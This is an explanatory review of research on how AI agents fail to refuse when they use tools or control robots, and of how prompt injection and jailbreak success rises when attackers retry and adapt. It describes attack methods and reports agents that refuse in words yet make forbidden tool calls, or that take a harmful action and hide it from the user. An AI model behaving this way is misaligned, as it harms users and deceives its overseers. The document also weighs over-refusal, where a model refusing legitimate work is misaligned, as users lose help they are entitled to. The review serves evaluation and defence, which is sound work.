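Some agents in the BrowserART tests wrote an apology and then carried on with the task. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) measured how often newer models do this. In February 2026, the researchers gave six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, simulated tools for fields such as finance, education and law, and asked them for data that the rules put off limits. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in writing in 266 runs but made a forbidden tool call in 211 of them (79%). The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7%.

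Cartagena and Teixeira scored the first message after the tool calls had ended. In some of these runs, the model may have fetched the records, seen what they contained and declined to pass them on. That is better than handing them over, but if a tool sends money or deletes files, refusing after the call is too late to prevent the harm.

With neutral instructions, Claude made no forbidden call in 80% of runs, while the other five models did so in 21% to 33%. Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of Claude's lead to its avoidance of tools, since it made no tool calls in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one tool call, all six models kept to the rules only 11% to 24% of the time. This second comparison is rather unfair to Claude, because an agent that recognizes a malicious request should not use its tools, and the comparison excludes the runs in which Claude didn't use them. Still, the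 finding suggests that Claude's protection came from its decision whether to start using tools, since it was no more careful than the other models once it had started.

A reminder in the system prompt to check whether each action was authorised raised the share of GPT-5.2's runs without forbidden calls from 31% to 73%, and Claude's to 95%. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) reports an even larger effect on AgentHarm. GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused none of the harmful tasks as plain tool-calling agents, but refused more than 90% once they had a safety-reasoning step and a tool for refusing, with no further training. Andriushchenko and colleagues measured a 48.9% refusal rate for GPT-4o on the same benchmark, so the two groups presumably set up the agent or counted refusals differently. The improvement within one set-up still shows that these models could recognise many of the harmful tasks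 they did not refuse as plain agents.

Better instructions help when a company controls the agent and an outsider attacks it as a user. But an attacker who builds an agent on the developer's API writes the system prompt and can leave out the reminder to check, so the model has to check without being reminded.

### What happens inside open-weight models

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, used a measure that a model's general willingness to refuse cannot distort. They looked only at harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, and calculated

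share that fails to carry over = (requests refused in chat that led to a forbidden tool call) / (requests refused in chat)

Across five open-weight models, the share ranged from 9.8% for Command R 7B to 51.9% for Qwen3-14B. The low figure offers limited reassurance because Command R 7B called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls broke a rule. Only the tool versions of the requests named the tools to use, so some of the gap between chat and tool results may come from the wording.

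To look for a cause, Gupta and colleagues compared each model's activations on harmful and harmless chat requests and treated the difference as a rough refusal signal. The signal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were present. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call fairly well. Restoring the signal to its strength in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from calling any tool. The signal evidently has some influence on actions, but boosting it is a crude way to make an agent avoid only the harmful ones.

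Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, tested directly whether training on written refusals changes what a model does. They gave seven small open-weight models a tool that fetches a web page. Before the training, the models wrote a refusal alongside about a third of their harmful tool calls. The researchers then trained each model on 80 harmful requests with plain written refusals and 80 harmless exchanges, none of which involved a tool.

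Nawal and colleagues found that refusal training in conversation carried over to tool use in three of seven models. In those three, the share of harmful requests that led to a tool call fell by 19.6, 54.8 and 61.5 percentage points, while the models still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests. In the other four, the same training damaged ordinary tool use, and two of them stopped calling the tool even for harmless requests. The researchers trained each model only once, so the results show that transfer can happen but not how often it would.

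### Where the leading models stand

Developers now test for malicious use of agents before each release. Anthropic tests whether its models will help attackers who use them in Claude Code, its coding agent, or to control a computer, and whether they will run political influence campaigns. In July 2026, it reported that Claude Opus 5 matched or beat Opus 4.8 across its agent safety tests. Opus 5 still refused to run influence campaigns, and in an automated audit it cooperated with misuse less than any other model Anthropic had tested.

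Progress has not been uniform. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5.1, cooperated with misuse more than Mythos 5 had and accepted more claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify. Accepting such claims is a particular problem for agents, because a request to probe a network or read someone's files is often legitimate if the user has permission and criminal otherwise. In OpenAI's tests of safe completions in agentic conversations, GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both comparisons show how safety changed from one model to the next, but they do not measure how much less safely a model still behaves as an agent than in chat.

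*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), an outside test, compares how models respond to harmful requests that include images with and without tools. Every model refused less often when it could use tools, and the rate of failure to refuse rose by 5.7 percentage points on average. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest failure rate without tools, 13.6%, which rose to 18.1% with them. These increases are far smaller than GPT-4o's 62 points in BrowserART, but the tests differ too much to establish a trend, and AgentHarm had already found a difference of only seven points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on plain requests.

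Judged by chat results alone, the best closed models now look excellent. In September 2026, Scale AI, a company that tests models for developers, ran 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse through six models. The prompts used 20 tactics for winning the model's cooperation, which made the test harder than one using direct requests. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports that the leading open-weight model gave harmful and usable help on 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed under 16%, and the two best stayed under 1%.

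All of these prompts were single chat messages, however. A model that gives an attacker usable help with 44% of such prompts is unlikely to become strict when it gets a command line, so a bad chat score is a useful warning about the agent. A good chat score is much weaker evidence that the agent is safe, because many of GPT-4o's refusals disappeared in the browser. Oathout and colleagues recommend testing a model as a coding agent that writes and runs code, with experts judging whether what it built is dangerous.

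### Robots as a new setting

The largest recent gap between refusal in conversation and refusal in action comes from robot control, which safety training has probably covered very little. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave seven frontier models control of a simulated two-armed robot, then tested six of them on a real one. The models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. The five tasks were to stab a doll, heat a can of compressed air, put a screwdriver in a toaster, put a lithium battery in water, and pour ammonia and bleach into one cup.

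When a user named the objects and asked for instructions in text, the models refused 73% of the time. When the models controlled a simulated robot, they refused between 18% and 25% of the time, depending on how they gave it commands. On the real robot, they refused in 18% of the 612 trials where they set gripper positions and 41% of the 252 trials where they set joint angles. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

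In many trials the models couldn't tell what they were looking at, which might explain why they didn't refuse. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the simulated agents a list of the objects. When the models had this list and were asked only for a written plan, they refused the tasks involving the can, the toaster and the battery in 51, 53 and 68 of 70 attempts each, but they never refused any of the three when controlling the robot. In the real trials, the models went along with heating the can in 174 runs and didn't mention pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them, although the same models bring up these dangers in text.

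Only the doll task is openly violent, and stabbing a doll injures nobody. In the other tasks the user might be careless rather than malicious, so much of the models' failure was a lack of foresight. The headline figures are therefore weaker evidence about attackers than they appear. Poor foresight is a less likely explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol's behaviour, because it refused to stab the doll in every text test that included the object list but attempted it in every simulated trial with the same list. Its refusal depended on the form of its output, a weakness that could lead to harm through a deliberate attack just as easily as by accident.

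### Missing examples or a limit of generalisation

Kumar and colleagues suspected in 2024 that developers had trained refusal on chats and simple tool calls but not on full agents. If that was the whole problem, developers could fix it by adding agent tasks to safety training, which they have since done. The past-tense experiment shows that suitable examples can quickly close a particular gap. Developers also report that models behave better when given malicious coding and computer tasks. This fits the same explanation, but reasoning and general ability improved over the same period and may explain part of the improvement.

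A less hopeful explanation is that refusal stays tied to the settings in which a model learned it, as Wei and colleagues' idea of mismatched generalisation implies. The gap would then return in each new setting. The robot experiment fits this explanation well, since the models of autumn 2026 showed a gap about as wide as GPT-4o's in a browser. The first explanation may also account for that result, if developers have yet to add robot examples to the training data. Even so, the main security problem would remain. If developers have to add examples for each setting, they will often do so after someone has found the gap, and a user who builds an agent can create settings that no developer anticipated.

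Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that some kinds of training carry over to new situations better than others. Training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of fictional ethical dilemmas improved their scores on that test, but not their results in separate audits of their behaviour. Training a model to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas cut its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though this training resembled the test much less. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did training on stories about AI systems behaving well.

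That result is evidence against a fixed limit on how far safety training generalises. It is also a reason not to judge safety training by tests that resemble it, since the narrowest training produced the most misleading improvement. But the model misbehaved in fictional situations, without an attacker trying to make it do so. A model that can explain why fraud is wrong may still help with a fraud if a user disguises it well enough or divides it into innocent-looking steps.

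The approach has not resolved the question at Anthropic either. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote in December that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey's judgement covers much more than refusal, and Anthropic has strong reasons to want the training to work.

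Refusal learned in conversation therefore carries over to actions to some extent, even in small models trained only on written refusals, and training on examples from the relevant setting extends it further. But nobody can yet predict from a model's chats how far refusal will carry over to a setting left out of its training. A more direct test would be to train one copy of a model on refusals in browser tasks and another on the reasons for those refusals, then compare how they behave as a kind of agent that neither was trained on.

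## What robustness scores show about attackers who adapt and retry

GPT-6 Astra fails on 0.21% of OpenAI's indirect prompt injections, but that rate is for a single attempt, and few serious attackers stop after one. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 15 would have about a 3% chance of at least one success, and one who made 1,000 would have an 88% chance. The risk implied by the same score therefore depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker can make. Real attempts aren't independent, so neither percentage is a forecast, and testers have to make repeated attempts to measure the actual risk.

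### From one attempt to two hundred

In February 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 against Shade, an automated attack tool from Gray Swan. Shade planted instructions where the model would come across them while operating a computer through its screen. Single attempts succeeded 17.8% of the time. When Shade could make 200 attempts at each scenario and refine its attack between them, it succeeded at least once in 78.6% of the scenarios. Extra safeguards around the model cut these figures to 9.7% and 57.1%. The attacker in this test is a third party, but a user who tries one jailbreak after another also becomes more likely to succeed at least once.

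If every attempt in every scenario had carried the same independent 17.8% chance of success, a given scenario would have survived 200 attempts about once in 10¹⁷ cases. Yet more than a fifth of the scenarios survived, so they must have differed greatly in difficulty. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds in a particular scenario. If p stays constant from one attempt to the next, the expected share of scenarios that fall within n attempts is

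average over scenarios of [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

A one-attempt score measures how often attacks work on average across scenarios. As the number of attempts grows, the score approaches the share of scenarios in which an attempt has any chance of working, so a 200-attempt score comes closer to measuring how many scenarios an attacker can break at all.

Three invented models show how far apart these can be. All three fail on 17.8% of single attempts.

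| Attempts per scenario | Every scenario breaks 17.8% of the time | Half break 35.6% of the time, half never | 17.8% always break, the rest never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.8% | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| 5 | 62.5% | 44.5% | 17.8% |
| 15 | 94.7% | 49.9% | 17.8% |
| 200 | over 99.9% | 50.0% | 17.8% |

Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. The table gives their results on the same test without the extra safeguards. "Thinking" means the model reasons at length before it acts.

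| Model | Success on one attempt | Scenarios broken within 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, with thinking | 17.8% | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.5, with thinking | 28.0% | 78.6% |
| Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 41.8% | 92.9% |
| Sonnet 4.5, without thinking | 19.0% | 92.9% |

Opus 4.6's failure rate on single attempts was more than a third lower than Opus 4.5's, but it was no better against an attacker with 200 attempts. Sonnet 4.5 without thinking was nearly as robust as Opus 4.6 on one attempt, but failed in almost every scenario when the attacker had 200. The 200-attempt percentages match 11 and 13 scenarios out of 14, so a difference of one scenario is seven points and probably means little. Still, a buyer who compared only the single-attempt results would have overrated both the progress between the two Opus models and the safety of Sonnet.

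The newer figures are much lower. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that the Shade attacker succeeded on 0.54% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5 in computer use and 0.56% in coding. The computer-use successes all came from one of the 14 scenarios, while the coding successes came from 13 of the 40. At 200 attempts per scenario, that is about 15 successes in computer use and about 45 in coding. A user whose work resembles the one weak computer-use scenario faces an attack that succeeds about once in 13 tries. In coding, an attacker who keeps trying can succeed in about a third of the scenarios, though each success takes more attempts on average.

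In the same tests, the attacker broke Opus 4.8 in 7 of the 14 computer-use scenarios and 23 of the 40 coding ones, so Opus 5 improved on both measures. Adding safeguards didn't always improve both. Anthropic tried probes that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. For Opus 4.8 in computer use, the probes lowered the share of successful attempts from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of broken scenarios rose from seven to eight, probably because of noise. The probes evidently slowed the attacker there without protecting many scenarios, whereas for Opus 5 in coding they cut the number of broken scenarios from 13 to 4.

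The results comparing different companies' models come from a benchmark that Gray Swan built on the public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). Anthropic reports that attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 3.1% and 20.0%. If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, attackers would have succeeded within 15 attempts about 38% of the time, nearly twice the measured rate. Extrapolating from a single-attempt score can therefore reveal the danger of repeated attempts, but it can also exaggerate it.

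How many attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker. Anthropic calls its tests deliberately permissive, since real attackers usually don't know exactly how the target's agent is set up, and repeated attempts increase the chance of detection. For Opus 4.6, it added that the scenarios were simplified and the planted instructions always discoverable, so success rates in real use would probably be lower. These points are fair, particularly for a company's private agent, but they are less reassuring for a product anyone can buy, because an attacker can practice on their own account and then use only the successful attack on the victim.

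Developers have often not published the figures needed to judge how models withstand repeated attacks. In early 2026, VentureBeat found that neither OpenAI's report on GPT-5.2 nor Google's report on Gemini 3 showed how attack success rates changed over repeated attempts. OpenAI has since begun to publish such figures. Its card for Astra gives an estimated success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on a larger version of Gray Swan's benchmark, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 0.21% success rate on a separate test would suggest about 3% within 15 attempts, but the two tests use different attacks, so the gap cannot be attributed to retrying alone.

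### Attackers who learn from each reply

The formula above assumes that p stays the same from one attempt to the next. That assumption fits an attacker who sends variations on one trick without looking at the results. An adaptive attacker reads each reply and revises the next attempt, so p can rise during the attack.

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measures how much adapting and retrying helps an attacker. Its benchmark has 21 scenarios in which one language model attacks another. In each scenario the defender has a job, such as sorting support tickets or judging a vendor, and a rule that an automatic check can test, such as never revealing a certain code. The attacker controls part of what the defender reads. It has up to 15 rounds and keeps a record of its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the scorer's feedback. The defender starts afresh each round, as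 a chatbot does when a user opens a new conversation.

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles, five times for every scenario and pairing, which made 945 contests. In the first round the attackers never beat Opus or GPT-5.4, and they beat Gemini 1% of the time. By the fifteenth round they had succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini. The success rate was still rising when the contests stopped, so 15 rounds gave no upper limit. (Jain and colleagues give slightly higher figures, 8.3% to 19.0%, in the abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference.)

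These numbers alone don't prove that the attackers learned anything, because a 1% chance of success per attempt gives a 14% chance of at least one success in 15 independent attempts. Jain and colleagues therefore ran a control on three of the scenarios, with the same limit of 15 attempts. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the defender's replies won 13 of 36 contests. Attackers without that history won none of 36, failing in all of their roughly 540 attempts. In these scenarios, at least, nearly all of the danger came from the feedback rather than from retrying alone.

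In another experiment on three scenarios, attackers won 31 of 54 contests when the defender had no memory of earlier rounds and 17 of 54 when it did. They won only 8 when the researchers rewrote the attackers' instructions to suit a continuing conversation. A long chat can let an attacker build up to a request, but it also lets the model detect repeated probing. This supports the layered view's emphasis on monitoring accounts, because a developer who links a user's separate conversations can restore some of the memory the model lacks.

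An attacker who adapts will also look for the target's weakest point, which an average hides. Opus and GPT-5.4 had overall failure rates too close to tell apart statistically. Jain and colleagues then picked two scenarios because their first results differed so much, and when they reran them with 60 contests per defender, the gaps remained.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
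| All 21 scenarios | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |
| Keeping a password secret | 50.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| Rejecting a forged claim of authority | 0.0% | 1.7% | 43.3% |

An attacker's best target depends on the goal. The model with the best average was the easiest of the three to get a password from, while Gemini, which kept the password most reliably, was the easiest to fool with a forged instruction. A partial fix can improve the average without removing such a weakness. On six scenarios, the attackers' overall success rate fell from 40.7% to 25.9% after the defenders were given one more paragraph, which told them to trust the main task over later additions that contradicted it. Attacks that relied on forged authority dropped from 23 successes in 90 contests to none, but attacks in the password scenario succeeded in 18 of 45 contests both before and after the change.

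The score also depends on the choice of attacker. Against GPT-5.4, the best single attacking model found 16 distinct inputs that worked, while all three together found 30. The comparison isn't clean, because the three together had three times as many contests, but testing with only that model would have missed nearly half of the known failures. Commercial models also refuse to try some of the attacks a tester wants, which a human attacker would not. These defenders only wrote text for a checker to score, whereas an agent with real tools would have had more chances both to do damage and to find out that something was wrong.

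The same model can get very different robustness scores against different attackers. Before February 2026, Anthropic tested computer use against an earlier version of Shade, which never succeeded against Opus 4.5 with thinking, even with 200 attempts. Anthropic and Gray Swan took the perfect score as a sign that the test had become too easy and brought in a stronger attacker, which succeeded against the same model in 78.6% of scenarios.

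In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually against a fixed list of known attacks or an automated method that nobody had tuned to the defence. The researchers chose an attack method to suit each defence and gave it ample computing power. They also held an online contest with more than 500 participants. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Two defences that add clarifying text to the model's prompt had let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of the adaptive attacks got past them.

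Three of the 12 defences trained models on attacks prepared in advance, and these also failed. That is evidence against safety training on a fixed set of examples, which OpenAI's researchers also criticise when explaining why they built GPT-Red. It is weaker evidence against training with an attacker that keeps adapting to the defender, because none of the three had used one at anything near GPT-Red's scale. Nasr and colleagues also aimed to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. A defence that eventually fails may still delay attackers, which is why the UK AI Security Institute counts the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak.

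Jailbreaks also succeed more often over a sustained attempt than on the first attempt. VentureBeat reports that Promptfoo, a company that tests AI products, raised its success rate against GPT-5.2 from 4.3% to 78.5% by using conversations of several turns.

People remain an important check because they think of attacks that automated tools don't. When Gray Swan opened its public contests in September 2024, participants broke some open models within minutes, and clever ones could usually jailbreak even OpenAI's and Anthropic's models within about a day. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, Kahn (2026) reports that Gray Swan's chief executive thinks developers have made their models substantially more robust since then. Attacking an agent also takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot, so fewer people are now able and willing to do it. A low success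 rate in a recent contest may therefore partly reflect a shortage of good attackers. Criminals face the same shortage for now, though a government or an automated attacker may not. Gray Swan offered $300,000 in prizes for its October contest on hijacking agents, which gives some idea of what it takes to attract skilled participants.

### Tests built from old failures

A fixed set of attacks gives every model the same test, but the way testers collect the attacks can bias the scores. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak prompts for Astra came from automated attackers instructed to break earlier GPT models. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score lower for this reason, and that such scores don't represent performance on ordinary traffic.

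Selecting prompts this way can make a new model look more robust than an old one when it isn't. Suppose the two models are equally robust, and each fails on a random 5% of a large pool of prompts. A tester keeps only the prompts that broke the old model. The old model therefore scores 0% on this set, while the new one fails on about 5% of it and scores about 95%. If the tester had kept the prompts that broke the new model instead, the scores would be reversed.

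The new model could even be worse. Its true failure rate over the whole pool is

0.05 · P(new fails, given that old failed) + 0.95 · P(new fails, given that old held)

and the test measures only the first of the two probabilities. A model that had learned to resist every old attack, but failed on 20% of the prompts its predecessor could handle, would score 100% on the test. Over the whole pool it would fail 19% of the time, nearly four times as often as the old model. Nothing suggests that Astra is like this, and its results against live attackers point the other way. The fixed test simply couldn't detect such a fault.

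Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful attacks three times each against each of their three models. The attacks worked in 67.2% of trials on the model they had originally beaten, but in only 11.8% on the other two. The original model would therefore seem a third more resistant without having changed, because some of the first successes were luck, though the replays also used a stricter test of success, which may explain part of the drop. A different model would look very robust, although fresh attacks had beaten all three in the main experiment. Successive models from one company probably share more weaknesses than models from rival companies do, so the distortion in OpenAI's test may be smaller.

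OpenAI took half the prompts from a held-out attacker, which addresses a separate problem, that Astra may have merely learned the habits of the attackers it trained against. This doesn't remove the selection, because the held-out attacker's prompts were also aimed at earlier models. Anthropic's coding test for Opus 5 has the same weakness, because Shade practised on a previous set of models before Anthropic used it on the new ones. Some of the fall from 7.03% of attempts for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5 may come from that practice on older models.

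Gray Swan reduces the bias by choosing attacks that work on several models, so that the failures don't all come from one model. But this favours attacks on weaknesses that models have in common, so a model with an unusual weakness can still score well. Scores also depend on which models were in the original competition. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's result isn't directly comparable with the others, because participants had attacked that model while producing the prompts.

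A model can score differently on two versions of the same benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol failed within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time on the 1,130 attacks in Anthropic's report and 27.0% of the time on the 1,810 in OpenAI's. Opus 5's 2.0% on Anthropic's set and Astra's 8.5% on OpenAI's therefore don't show that Opus 5 is four times as robust. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards enabled, while Anthropic tested its models without them. Opus 5's failure rate was a tenth of Sol's on Anthropic's set, and Astra's was about a third of Sol's on OpenAI's. This suggests that Opus 5 is harder to hijack, but only a test of both models on fresh attacks would settle it.

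### The perfect score of a model that refuses everything

A model that refuses every request will resist every jailbreak, however skilled the attacker is and however many attempts the test allows. A developer can also raise a model's robustness score by making it refuse more readily, even if it gets no better at telling an attack from an honest question.

Anthropic's test of Claude Code shows why the two kinds of error, complying with malicious requests and refusing legitimate ones, should be reported together. The test has 61 malicious requests and 61 legitimate but sensitive ones, such as checking a website for vulnerabilities. Each model received every request ten times.

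| Model | Malicious requests it failed to refuse | Legitimate requests it failed to help with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 7.63% | 8.45% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9.75% | 0.36% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.58% | 0.18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.00% | 0.18% |

Sonnet 5 has the best score in the first column, but it stopped only about two more of the 61 malicious requests than Opus 5 did, and it failed to help with about five more of the legitimate ones. The balance looks worse when attackers are rare. If one request in 1,000 is malicious, then out of 100,000 requests Sonnet 5 would stop about three more malicious ones than Opus 5 and fail to help with more than 8,000 additional legitimate ones. That might well be worth it if the three requests were for help with a mass-casualty weapon, but for most of the requests in this test it probably isn't.

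By contrast, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate security tasks more often than any other model in the comparison, and refused malicious ones least often. This may only mean that the developer moved the threshold for refusing. A model that refused more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones would be clearer evidence of better judgement. OpenAI claims that Astra does both compared with GPT-5.6 in its tests on challenging conversations. But these are not the jailbreak tests, so Astra may still be overcautious with the kinds of request that attackers imitate, especially in cybersecurity.

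Jain and colleagues ran into the same difficulty in an open competition where teams built defences around the same model, gpt-oss-20b. The rate of successful attacks was 26.5 percentage points higher against the worst defence than against the best. To check for over-refusal, a judge model rated whether each defence still gave useful answers to ordinary requests, and the median team passed 96.6% of these checks on the first attempt. So most teams did not achieve their security through blanket refusals. However, the ordinary requests came from a separate set of practice tasks, and a defence could answer those well while being far too suspicious in the tasks that attackers targeted.

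Safeguards outside the model need the same scrutiny. Anthropic found no jailbreak of critical severity in Claude Fable 5.1, but it had given the classifiers a wider safety margin while it worked on their accuracy. If Anthropic later narrows the margin, it will have to repeat the attacks, because the earlier result was obtained under the stricter setting.

An agent can also score well without resisting any attack. If it gets lost on a website, it will never read the instructions an attacker planted there. In a browser test of Opus 4.6, Anthropic therefore counted only the injections that the model had seen. Otherwise an agent that navigated badly might have looked safer than a capable one, and its apparent robustness would have disappeared as soon as it learned to navigate. A model that suspects a test may also behave better than it would with a real attacker. *Anthropic should measure the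 effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found signs of such awareness influencing choices in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 but said little about how it changed the model's behaviour.

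## Can training make agents ignore instructions planted by third parties?

Refusing every request would prevent jailbreaks, but refusal is a poor response to a planted instruction because the user is honest and wants the task done. Suppose a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails, and a stranger's marketing email tells it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. Marking an email as read is harmless in itself, and the agent would be right to do it if the user asked. Here, the agent has to recognise that the instruction came from someone with no authority to give it, ignore it, and still read the rest of the inbox. If it stops working instead, the user gets no summary.

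Researchers build both demands into the reward. In *PIPETTE*, a group led from the University of Waterloo gives the standard form for an agent under attack:

r = U · (1 − A)

The agent earns a reward only if it completes the user's task and doesn't carry out the planted instruction. OpenAI requires the same of the models that GPT-Red attacks in training. But an agent that detects the attack and gives up gets zero, as does one that obeys the attacker, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two failures.

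### The instruction hierarchy

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) proposed training models to rank instructions by source, with the developer's system message first, the user's messages second and the output of tools last. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction that fits the higher ones and ignore one that conflicts with them. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, but should not sell the customer a car for a dollar.

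The researchers built separate training examples for lower-ranking instructions that fit with higher-ranking ones and for those that conflict with them. For the first kind, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different ranks, and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. For the second, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking instruction. To get realistic examples for web browsing, they used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model to insert instructions into search results. They then trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on all these examples, using both imitation and reinforcement learning from human feedback.

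The training raised robustness by up to 63% on the main tests and by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of the training, including injections through tools other than the browser. Describing the hierarchy in the system message, without the training, was much less effective. However, the trained model more often refused harmless requests that resembled attacks.

For browsing and tool use, Wallace and colleagues simplified the problem by treating every instruction the model encountered as one to ignore. That is too strict for many current agents. A coding agent installing a program, for example, needs to follow the steps on the program's web page, which a third party wrote. *PIPETTE* uses a looser rule, under which outside content may supply information for the user's goal but may not authorise a new goal. This rule is closer to what users want but harder to apply, because an extra installation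 step could be a real requirement or an attack.

OpenAI has since trained the hierarchy into its models, including the open-weight gpt-oss-20b. The Waterloo group tested that model on 40 tasks against an attacker that could revise its injection up to 248 times per task. The attacker hijacked the agent in 92.5% of the tasks, which the group's own adversarial training reduced to 10%. Training a model to follow the hierarchy evidently does not ensure that it will do so under sustained attack, though further training can help a great deal.

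### One stream of text

A language model receives its input as a single sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where the system message ends and where a tool's output begins, but the model has to learn from examples how much weight to give the text after each marker. Wallace and colleagues compared the hierarchy to an operating system, which doesn't let ordinary programs run with the system's privileges. They also pointed to databases, where programmers stopped a similar attack by no longer treating users' input as commands. Ordinary software enforces the separation in both cases, but a trained model has only a learned tendency to respect it, and an attacker can look for text that overcomes that tendency.

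The labels can also be wrong. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that training teaches models to give more influence to text under a privileged label, so if an error in the surrounding software puts a stranger's text under that label, the stranger gains that influence. Better training in the hierarchy could then make the model obey the mislabelled text more reliably. Attackers can also forge the labels. In the Waterloo tests, one forgery attack hijacked Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, 46.2% of the time when it had no defence. A common defence that marks off untrusted text with extra delimiters lowered this only to 45.7%.

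### The Gray Swan arena

In 2025 Google tried this kind of training on Gemini. According to SecurityWeek, an adaptive attack in an email scenario succeeded 99.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 53.6% of the time against the hardened Gemini 2.5. Outside tests have since used human-written attacks to compare many more models.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition on Gray Swan's public platform, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered tool use, coding and operating a computer through its screen. Each began partway through a legitimate task, when the agent was about to read text a third party could have written, such as a product review or a code comment. The participant wrote that text, and the agent took one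 more turn. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then hid it from the user in its reply.

Participants knew more than most real attackers do, because they could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. But they could not manipulate the agent gradually over several turns.

Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates understate how often the agents obeyed, because an attack counted only if the agent also concealed the harmful action. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and hid it in roughly half of those. Participants succeeded at least once against Gemini in all 37 scenarios included in the results, and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

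Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models and two others. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro. Those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model, while those that had succeeded against the weakest models almost never worked on Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios against nine models. The researchers, who include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, take this as a sign of a common weakness in how models learn to follow instructions. They conclude that agents need limits built into their design in addition to training.

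Those models predate the largest training efforts. Gray Swan has since held further rounds and turned the best attacks into benchmarks, which developers run on newer models. The table gives the estimated chance that an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts, averaged over scenarios, as OpenAI and Anthropic report it.

| Model | Attacks in the benchmark | Added safeguards | Success within 15 attempts |
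|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 | On | 8.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,810 | Not specified | 27.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 | Off | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1,130 | Off | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,130 | Off | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 1,130 | As sold to the public | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,130 | As sold to the public | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1,130 | As sold to the public | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1,130 | As sold to the public | 43.9% |

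The rate fell by about two-thirds both from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and from Sol to Astra. Astra's safeguards and the age of the attacks may account for some of this, but drops this large are hard to explain without progress in the models' training.

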